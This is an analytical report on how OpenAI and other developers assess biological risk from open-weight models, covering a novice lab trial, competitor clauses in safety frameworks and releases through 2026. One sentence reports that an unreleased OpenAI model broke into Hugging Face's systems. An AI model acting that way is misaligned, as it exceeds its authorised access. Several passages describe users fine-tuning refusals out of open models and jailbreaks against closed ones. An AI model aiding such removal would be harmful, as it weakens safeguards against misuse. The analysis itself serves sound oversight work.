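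Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested their models for biological risk, so OpenAI had to measure the baselines itself. This gave it a conflict of interest, because high scores for the Chinese models would make its own release look safer. But its testing methods tended to lower those scores, so the conflict probably does not explain the result.

A study by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence that the tests predict how much a model helps people at a computer. It included all four of the automated SecureBio tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. The study gave some of its 57 novices AI models and others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three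 of the four tests that allowed this comparison. But people who can answer test questions may still be far from able to grow a virus.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of novices in a real laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants used harmless stand-ins and worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

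The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a considerable benefit.

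The trial was too small for such low success rates. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did make more progress, leading at 21 of 22 recorded steps.

For gpt-oss, the result is mildly reassuring. The participants had access to o3, which was generally more capable than the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and to several other strong models. If those models together gave novices only modest help, gpt-oss probably would not have given them much more. But nobody had fine-tuned the models in the trial for biology, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the kind of worst-case estimate that Wallace and colleagues wanted.

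The trial also did not compare one model with another. A direct test of OpenAI's claim would give gpt-oss to one group and a Chinese model to another. The difference between the models would presumably be smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it, so that trial would need many more people still.

One explanation for the result is that novices lack practical skill, which no chatbot can supply. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a difference of a few points on a biology test hardly matters.

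Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge that explanation. Working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, they went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 had completed the task, which suggests that most failed at the bench. The notebooks tell a different story. Many people had requested both right and wrong materials, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore closer to 12 in 29, or 41%, than to 12 in 56, or 21%. (The 29 may also have been more skilled than the rest, so 41% could be too high for an average novice.)

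The models in the trial had often given bad advice at a stage that could be solved entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The trial's models had misled novices despite doing well on published biology benchmarks, including one on DNA assembly, so good scores did not guarantee good advice. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the quality of a model's answers does matter to a novice, and a lead like the one gpt-oss had on TroubleshootingBench could matter too.

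A lack of practical skill may also be less of an obstacle than many people assume. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, which surprised the trial's designers. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

Estimating how much laboratory uplift would change the risk of an outbreak requires judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial probably rules out an average uplift that large for the models of that summer, but not for later ones. Active Site has since planned a new study of novices for 2026,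 according to *Active Site*, a page from the research training program MATS.

A developer of open models can do less with such results than a developer of closed ones. METR (2026) published the reflections of a researcher who helped run the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The researcher recommends running one about every six months, with quicker tests in between, but only where a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, when the participants still had more than two weeks of laboratory work left.

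## How much weight company rules give to other developers' models

OpenAI's documents suggest that its comparison with Chinese models only supported a decision to release gpt-oss that the company already had other grounds for. The comparison may still have been necessary in practice, in which case OpenAI would have withheld the weights without it. The documents give less support to the possibility that the comparison was sufficient and that OpenAI would have released even a High model as long as a Chinese one was equally capable.

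### What the comparison decided for gpt-oss

OpenAI's rules called for maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss but not for comparing it with other developers' open models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must test a model in a way that fits the access outsiders will get, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it will publish. It does not have to check whether a model below the High threshold would advance what other developers' open models can do. When a model's scores stay under the company's thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI writes that it "chose to investigate" the comparison because it planned to publish the weights.

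The same rules make it unlikely that the comparison was sufficient. If OpenAI had rated gpt-oss High, it would have needed safeguards that it could hardly enforce on a downloaded model, and a match with Qwen would not by itself have removed that requirement. OpenAI has a clause for easing its safeguards after a competitor's release, but it did not invoke the clause for gpt-oss and had no reason to, since it judged the model to be below High.

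It is harder to tell whether the comparison was necessary. Altman promised an open model before any of the three Chinese baselines existed, so OpenAI was willing to plan a release before it knew how good they would be. But it could still have dropped the plan, and it did postpone the release. Until Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, gpt-oss looked like a modest step forward for open models. If both had come out in September instead, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a modest step was acceptable, and it has never explained what it would have done.

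It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership or both used the comparison with Chinese models, because neither body's deliberations are public. In the model card, OpenAI credits the group with the finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High, but presents the answer about Chinese models as its own and does not mention the group. OpenAI's leadership then made the final decision. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish its reasoning for major deployments and any other decisive context. The model card includes both findings but does not rank them.

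The comparison could have influenced OpenAI's decision without being a formal condition. METR reports that OpenAI decides whether a model is High through a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, available safeguards "and more". People making a close call may be readier to accept "below High" if they believe the classification will make little difference. There is no evidence that this happened with gpt-oss, but the published record could not show it if it had.

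### Why outsiders cannot check the High finding

OpenAI has not disclosed what a model must score to count as High, a omission METR complained about, although the company says it set those thresholds before testing. OpenAI asked METR to judge only whether the company had stated its criteria clearly and drawn out the model's abilities properly, not whether the criteria were sound.

The choice of rule could change the result. Fine-tuned gpt-oss had a mixed record against the human baselines, and three invented rules show what follows:

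| Rule for counting a model as High | Tests passed | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the lower baseline on all five tests | 3 of 5 | Below High |
| Beat the lower baseline on most tests | 3 of 5 | High |
| Beat the higher baseline on most tests | 2 of 5 | Below High |

OpenAI's model card gives a few clues about its actual rule. It calls ProtocolQA "a required component of the assessment" and uses the 80th-percentile expert score as an "indicative threshold" on TroubleshootingBench. If a model has to pass ProtocolQA to be rated High, the finding that gpt-oss falls short of High holds under either expert baseline, because gpt-oss scored below both. That makes the finding fairly credible. But outsiders have to infer the rule from the result, so they can't reliably check whether OpenAI followed it.

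Secrecy also makes it hard to see whether the threshold moves. Ideally, METR would have developers publish their thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. It concedes that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench in response to the outside review, so it must have chosen that test's threshold while work on gpt-oss was under way. As a compromise, METR would allow regular updates if developers share them before testing. Without a rule like that, a company could raise its threshold a little with each release and nobody outside would know.

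The finding that gpt-oss was below High is partly a comparison with o3. In the model card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on four of the five biology tests, and it had already placed o3 below High. This comparison differs from the one with Qwen in two ways. A competitor's release cannot change o3's score, and o3's classification did not depend on monitoring or other safeguards that an open model would lack, because OpenAI's framework requires it to test versions of its models that hardly ever refuse.

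The weakness is that any mistake about o3 carries over to gpt-oss. Greenblatt thought there was a substantial chance that o3 had already crossed a similar threshold. OpenAI's framework also lets classifications carry over when the company distills, fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below High. The new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain, so insignificant gains could accumulate over several versions. OpenAI recognized this problem when it treated ChatGPT agent as High, which shows that it can stop carrying a classification over, but the framework relies on the company to notice when it should.

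### The fixed baseline in OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI dates its current framework April 15, 2025. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and the hacking ability of an upcoming model, Astra, as the reasons for stricter safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates to 2023. Neither account mentions a change in how OpenAI treats competitors' models. In September, OpenAI was still assessing Astra against the 2025 definition of Critical.

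Other developers' models are relevant at several points in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI effectively excludes them at two. One is the High threshold for biology, which uses tools from 2021 as its baseline. The other is the test for which dangers OpenAI tracks. A danger has to be "net new", meaning that an attacker of the same kind could not do the same harm, on the same scale or for the same cost, with existing resources. OpenAI again gives 2021 as its example and adds that these resources exclude frontier AI.

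If a Chinese company published a model that reliably helped novices make a known pathogen, the danger would still be net new under OpenAI's wording, because people could not have done this without frontier AI. If "existing tools" had its ordinary meaning, the danger would no longer be new, and a company could stop tracking it just as it became most serious.

In May 2026 OpenAI restated its biology threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The document sorts models into risk tiers, and Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons uses the same 2021 baseline as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The tier below covers models that offer little advantage over public information or search engines, or minor benefits to experts. The new document also covers disasters that cause more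 than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower minimum than in the Preparedness Framework.

### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

A Chinese release cannot move OpenAI's High threshold, but it could change what OpenAI has to do about a model that crosses it. Another developer might release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards in that field, on three conditions:

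- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge publicly that it is making the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk in the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This applies the counterfactual argument for gpt-oss to safeguards. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

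If, for example, OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts to misuse a High model and a competitor's stopped 10%, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 50% and still be far more protective than the competitor. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective therefore allows a very large drop, and the limit on overall risk has to prevent it. But if attackers can already use the competitor's model, OpenAI could argue that even a large drop adds little risk. The least careful developer would then have set the standard, an outcome that Williams and colleagues at GovAI warn about.

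The clause would help OpenAI least with an open-weight release. Almost any safeguard on a closed product would be more protective than those on a Chinese open model, since users can train away the open model's refusals. But users could do the same to an OpenAI model if its weights were published, so OpenAI would need a safeguard that survives fine-tuning to remain more protective. Removing hazardous material from the training data is one candidate, but OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini suggested that its filtering had not made gpt-oss less capable in biology.

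The requirement to confirm a competitor's capability also demands more than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. OpenAI tested the Chinese models largely as released, which can easily miss what a determined attacker would get from them. To show that one of them had High capability, OpenAI would probably have to fine-tune it and then apply thresholds that only OpenAI knows. Outsiders could not easily check the finding that justified a change, only that the company had announced one.

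OpenAI has another way to take competitors into account, with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards on a High model are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on other companies' models that have crossed the threshold and public evidence about those models' safeguards. OpenAI does not require itself to announce how much this affected the decision, or to remain more protective than the competitor. It may intend the stricter clause to govern every case in which a competitor's model leads to weaker safeguards, but the framework is not explicit about this.

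OpenAI presented the clause in April 2025 as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism immediately. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, makes the more basic objection that OpenAI generally does not specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires OpenAI to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard but does not specify the level. A company with that much freedom might never need to invoke a competitor's release, because it could conclude that weaker safeguards were sufficient anyway.

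A written clause is still somewhat better than none. A company under commercial pressure may relax its rules with or without a procedure for doing so, and this clause at least requires the company to announce the change.

### Whether Amazon counts open models as tools

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published around the Paris AI summit in early 2025, defines its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly by comparison with other public resources. A model crosses the threshold if it offers expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and if that instruction gives "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools.

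Amazon does not make clear whether an open-weight model counts as a publicly available tool. Anyone can download such a model, and most people would call it a tool. But Amazon's only example is internet search, which suggests it had older technology in mind. When it describes its experiments with people, it mentions "existing tools/technology" as a possible comparison, which could include other AI models. Unlike OpenAI, Amazon does not set a date for its baseline.

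The choice of baseline could decide whether a model crosses the risk threshold. Suppose 5% of novices complete a harmless stand-in task with a search engine, 30% with the best Chinese open model and 32% with a new Amazon model. Amazon's model adds 27 percentage points over search but only 2 over the Chinese model, a gain hardly anyone would call material. With the Chinese model as the baseline, Amazon could deploy its model without the extra safeguards that the search baseline would require.

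Amazon's practice so far only partly shows how much weight it gives to other developers' models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company applied the threshold to one of its closed models. The evaluation compared the model's scores on automated tests with those of two earlier Amazon models, but not with those of Chinese models. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 49% on ProtocolQA, against 48% and 34% for its predecessors, and 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 22%.

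Those scores were not decisive. Amazon also commissioned a study by the consultancy Nemesys Insights, with nearly 800 participants, which placed the model below the overall weapons threshold. The study did find meaningful uplift in planning radiological attacks, and Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. Krishna and colleagues' summary of the study doesn't specify what tools the comparison group had, so it doesn't show whether Amazon would let participants use Qwen.

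If an Amazon model crossed the threshold, publishing its weights would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. Amazon relies on filters that screen users' prompts and the model's answers, and on security that keeps outsiders from obtaining the weights, but a downloaded model would have neither. The definition of a public tool would therefore matter most if Amazon wanted to publish a capable model's weights.

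### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU code

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI does not promise to seek regulation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and tied its willingness to hold back more closely to what its competitors do.

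In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. It argues that one company's safeguards protect society little if other developers are careless. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a competitor to release a dangerous model first.

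Meta's rules are especially relevant because the company published the Llama models openly. The most serious category in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework covers models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this wording could let a competitor's release take a Meta model out of the category, because the model would no longer be unique once an equally capable Chinese one was available. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria, including the test for net-new risks. Unlike OpenAI's test, Meta's version referred to existing tools without specifying a date or excluding frontier AI.

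The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also allows comparisons between models. A company that signs it can do less testing on a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. But the company needs good information about the reference model and grounds to regard its risks as acceptable. A dangerous Chinese model would fail that requirement, so a company could not use this provision to test less just because such a model is already available.

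OpenAI's commitments under the code give it little scope to use the clause in its Preparedness Framework. The company may use market analyses and lessons from other deployed models when it assesses risk, but if the remaining risk is unacceptable, it does not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk. The passages on accepting risk and choosing safeguards include no exception for a competitor's release. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law. Relaxing a safeguard under the framework would not remove any legal duty to keep it.

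### Which clauses a Chinese release could change

Apart from the EU code's rule on testing, these provisions fall into three kinds. Some companies build a baseline of available tools into their thresholds, some allow themselves to relax safeguards after a competitor's release, and some set thresholds that stay fixed whatever competitors do. OpenAI's High threshold is of the third kind even though it includes a baseline, because that baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021.

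| Provision | Kind | Possible effect of an equally capable Chinese open model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Fixed threshold | None |
| OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases | Permission to relax safeguards | Weaker safeguards on a High model, if three conditions hold |
| OpenAI's review of whether safeguards are sufficient | Permission to relax safeguards | Could count in favor of weaker safeguards |
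| Anthropic's 2025 clause | Permission to relax safeguards | Weaker safeguards, with a public acknowledgment of the risk |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 reservation | Permission to relax safeguards | Could count as a reason not to adopt a safeguard |
| Amazon's weapons threshold | Baseline in the threshold | Could keep a model below the line, if open models count as tools |
| Meta's most serious category in 2025 | Baseline in the threshold | Could keep a model out of the category |

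Most of these provisions concern models at or near the capability level a company considers dangerous. Below that level, the companies have no special safeguards to relax. OpenAI's rules therefore allowed it to publish gpt-oss whether or not Qwen existed, though the Chinese models could still have affected whether OpenAI thought the release was wise.

A threshold that rises with the available tools is harder for outsiders to notice than a clause like OpenAI's, which permits a company to relax its safeguards. To use such a clause, a company has to admit that its model is dangerous and that it is lowering its protections. It may never have to admit either if its threshold keeps rising, because its model never crosses the threshold. Amazon could remove the uncertainty about its own threshold by stating which tools it counts and as of what date.

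## Whether later Western releases raised the accepted level

Western developers have published several strong open-weight models since gpt-oss. None of those releases clearly shows that a developer accepted more biological risk because Chinese models were already available, though there is little public evidence on biology. Meta's Muse Spark Open is the hardest release to explain, because three months before publishing its weights, Meta had been unable to rule out a high biological risk from an earlier version of the same model.

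### What would count as a ratchet

Showing that the accepted level has ratcheted upward would require evidence that later releases are more capable in biology than earlier ones, that their developers cite already available models as a reason why release is safe, and that at least one developer has relaxed or passed a limit it used to keep.

Rising capability alone does not show that the accepted level rose, because capability would also rise if every developer obeyed a fixed limit that none had reached yet. For example, if a company sets a limit of 70 on a biology test and its open models go from 50 to 65, it has not released a model it would have rejected before.

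A developer's reason for citing a Chinese model matters. A company may cite Kimi to show customers that its own model writes code as well, or to argue that its model adds little danger because Kimi is already online. Only the argument about danger uses a competitor's release to justify the company's own. Competition for customers can still push a company to publish a stronger model, but the company then needs another reason to call that model safe.

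This part of the test can miss a real ratchet. If a company privately used Qwen to justify a release but never mentioned it, its public record would look the same as if it had ignored Qwen. Finding the argument in a company's documents would therefore be strong evidence that the company relied on it, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the company didn't.

A limit can also become looser without anyone rewriting it, if a company decides that a new model falls below a threshold when a similar model did not.

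By this test, gpt-oss did not raise the accepted level on its own. OpenAI did use Chinese models as a baseline in its argument, and gpt-oss was better than those models at troubleshooting experiments, but OpenAI reported that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold.

### The releases since gpt-oss

American open models had fallen far behind Chinese ones by the autumn of 2026. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one until Meta published Muse Spark Open and the American company Reflection AI introduced Beam, its first model. Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 the same week and published the weights later in October. Amazon followed with Ergo in December.

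| Model | Date | Biology tests published | Baselines named for biology | Chinese baselines? | Stated reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Five in-house tests, plus SecureBio's | o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking, Kimi K2 | Yes, three of the four | An American open alternative |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | No scores in the announcement, which refers to the model card | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | Wide access to advanced AI; progress in safety research |
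| Beam (Reflection AI) | October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | None among the launch benchmarks; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Customers want control of their AI, and an American open model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | By December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
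| Recent Gemma models (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Inkling 2 Small (maker unknown) | By December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Developers marked "unknown" may have tested their models for biological risk and published the results, so those entries are not evidence for or against a ratchet. Inkling 2 Small may not be Western. It is unclear whether OpenAI has released another open-weight model since gpt-oss, though none of the seven open models that Amazon compared with Ergo came from OpenAI.

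That leaves Meta and Amazon as the two later developers whose reasons and testing can be examined at all.

### Meta's Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark on October 15, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2, which Meta had previously kept on its own servers.

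Meta had assessed the earlier versions under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its April 2026 update and renaming of the framework it had adopted the year before. Meta called the new version significantly more rigorous. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks of the first Muse Spark acceptable, but only for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant.

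Version 1.1 followed in July. Meta (2026) tested it without protections and could not rule out that it met the "high risk" threshold, both for chemical and biological dangers and for cybersecurity. Meta then added several layers of mitigations, judged that these reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model on that basis.

Meta's "cannot rule out" finding is cautious, much like OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT agent, and does not mean that Meta thought version 1.1 could help a terrorist. But the July release depended on the mitigations, and publishing weights weakens or removes them.

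In October, Meta nevertheless wrote that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". This could be true in at least three ways.

Meta may have found that the open version stayed below the high-risk threshold even without mitigations, perhaps because Meta had removed some of the model's biology knowledge or because better tests had resolved the doubt from July. If so, Meta kept to a fixed limit on capability.

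Or Meta may have counted safety training as a mitigation. It gave the open version extra safety training and reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". This would be a much weaker basis for release, because users can train refusals away. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, and PyTorch announced support for reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open the day Meta released the model. That support has ordinary business uses, but it also reduces the engineering needed to retrain the model.

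The rules may also have changed. In July Meta applied its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and in October it referred to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. This may only be a new name. If the thresholds also changed, a limit that Meta followed in July may no longer have applied in October.

Detailed results are in the model card, and Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon". The most useful comparison would be between the open version and version 1.1 on biology, with refusals removed from both. If the open version scored clearly lower, that would suggest that Meta kept its limit. If the two scored about the same, Meta would have released, without enforceable protections, a level of capability that it had recently thought needed them. OpenAI published its paper on the same day as gpt-oss, whereas Meta planned to publish its full report after releasing weights that it could not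 withdraw.

Even in that worst case, Chinese models would not be Meta's stated reason, because the October announcement doesn't mention them. Its title compares Muse Spark Open only with other American models, and the text presents open release as a way to spread the benefits of AI and advance safety research across the field. The announcement links to *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and says he considers concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions more dangerous than spreading it widely.

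Someone who accepts that argument would want to publish capable models even if no Chinese company had done so. The argument could lead a developer to accept more risk without using any baseline. If Meta did accept more biological risk in October, the argument explains that decision at least as well as a comparison with Qwen would.

Meta keeps some models closed. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that the company wants to keep a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, cited security and performance. That might reflect a safety limit, but selling its best model and giving away the next best would also make commercial sense.

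### Amazon's Ergo and the coding comparisons

Amazon's stated reasons for releasing Ergo are about customers. Amazon (2026) said at the launch that customers want open weights so that they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that they had specifically asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) also presents the model as a new option for businesses.

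Amazon compares Ergo with two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on benchmarks for coding, science and machine learning, and professional work. None of these benchmarks tests dangerous biology. Amazon has run such tests on Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, and Krishna and colleagues published the results in January 2026. Amazon applies its safety framework to its frontier models and markets Ergo as one, so one would expect a similar evaluation of Ergo.

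Chinese releases may have made Amazon's weapons threshold harder for Ergo to cross, if the company counts open models as publicly available tools. But in explaining the release, Amazon has not used its comparison with Kimi and GLM as a safety argument.

It would be tempting to fill the gap with the coding scores, and reason that Ergo is about as good as Kimi and therefore adds about as little danger. Amazon's own figures show why that doesn't work. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark, and Terminal-Bench Science is from the science category:

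| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.3 | 2.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Beam | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.7 | 0.2 |

Ergo beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at coding but scores less than a third as high on the science tasks. GLM-5.3 comes within five points of Ergo on coding but gets only about a quarter of Ergo's science score. Neither score measures the ability to help with a biological weapon. Results on two kinds of computer work can differ this much, so a coding score is a poor substitute for a biology test.

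Muse Spark Open trails both Chinese models in this table and on every other benchmark in Amazon's full comparison. Meta's release therefore did not advance the general frontier of open models, whatever its effect in biology.

### How far the Chinese baseline has moved

The three Chinese models that OpenAI used in August 2025 would be a badly outdated baseline now. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. By December, Amazon was comparing Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

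The best public measurement of this progress is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with the 80.1% OpenAI had reported for gpt-oss-120b.

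GPQA's biology questions cover only ordinary science, and the test no longer separates the leading models. CAISI gives the closed Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 90.9%, slightly below GLM-5.2, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The same assessment places GLM-5.2 behind the American frontier overall.

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own private software test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A Western developer who relied on a Chinese company's published scores could therefore set the baseline too high, which would make its own release look safer than it is. OpenAI avoided this for gpt-oss by testing the Chinese models itself.

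Open models have been catching up in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

For biology, the most direct evidence is an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* summarizes its findings. On biology and cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. (Dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm.)

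GPT-5.5 is a demanding standard. SecureBio tested a pre-release version in April 2026 with OpenAI's biological filter switched off. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It beat every specialist who had taken that test, as well as every specialist on the tests of molecular biology and of work with dangerous pathogens. SaferAI used different tests, so these results do not give a score for GLM-5.2, but they show roughly the level of capability that GLM-5.2 is said to be "a few months behind".

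OpenAI began treating its strongest products as High in biology in July 2025, about nine months before SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. If GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by less than nine months, it may be as capable in biology as products that OpenAI would not have released without High safeguards. This inference depends on a rough estimate of the gap, and OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution. In 2025, OpenAI's two tests for gpt-oss, a fixed threshold and a comparison with Chinese models, both favored release. If the inference is right, the Chinese baseline has since risen past the level where the two tests agreed, and the comparison might still allow the release of a model that matched GLM-5.2 in 2026 when the threshold did not.

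Refusals complicate the estimate because they lower a closed model's score for reasons unrelated to ability, which can make an open competitor look closer than it is. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about dangerous pathogens and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, though both did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones they answered. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. If closed models also refused often in biology and SaferAI did not correct for it, the real gap is wider than a few months, but an attacker could narrow it by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 for biology.

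SaferAI's Henry Papadatos drew a different lesson from the results: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A slightly weaker model that anyone can download and that refuses nothing may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one behind filters. Closed models are not secure either. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a company can patch those. The open model may well be the better choice for an attacker who wants dependable help, and it sets the baseline for other open releases.

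The Next Web adds that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI came later, since it uses the release of GLM-5.3 as an example.

### What governments have tested

Government testers have repeatedly evaluated Chinese models, but mostly for hacking ability, as in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, mathematics and scientific knowledge, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

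CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a biology component, which measures how readily the model answers sensitive questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered much more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

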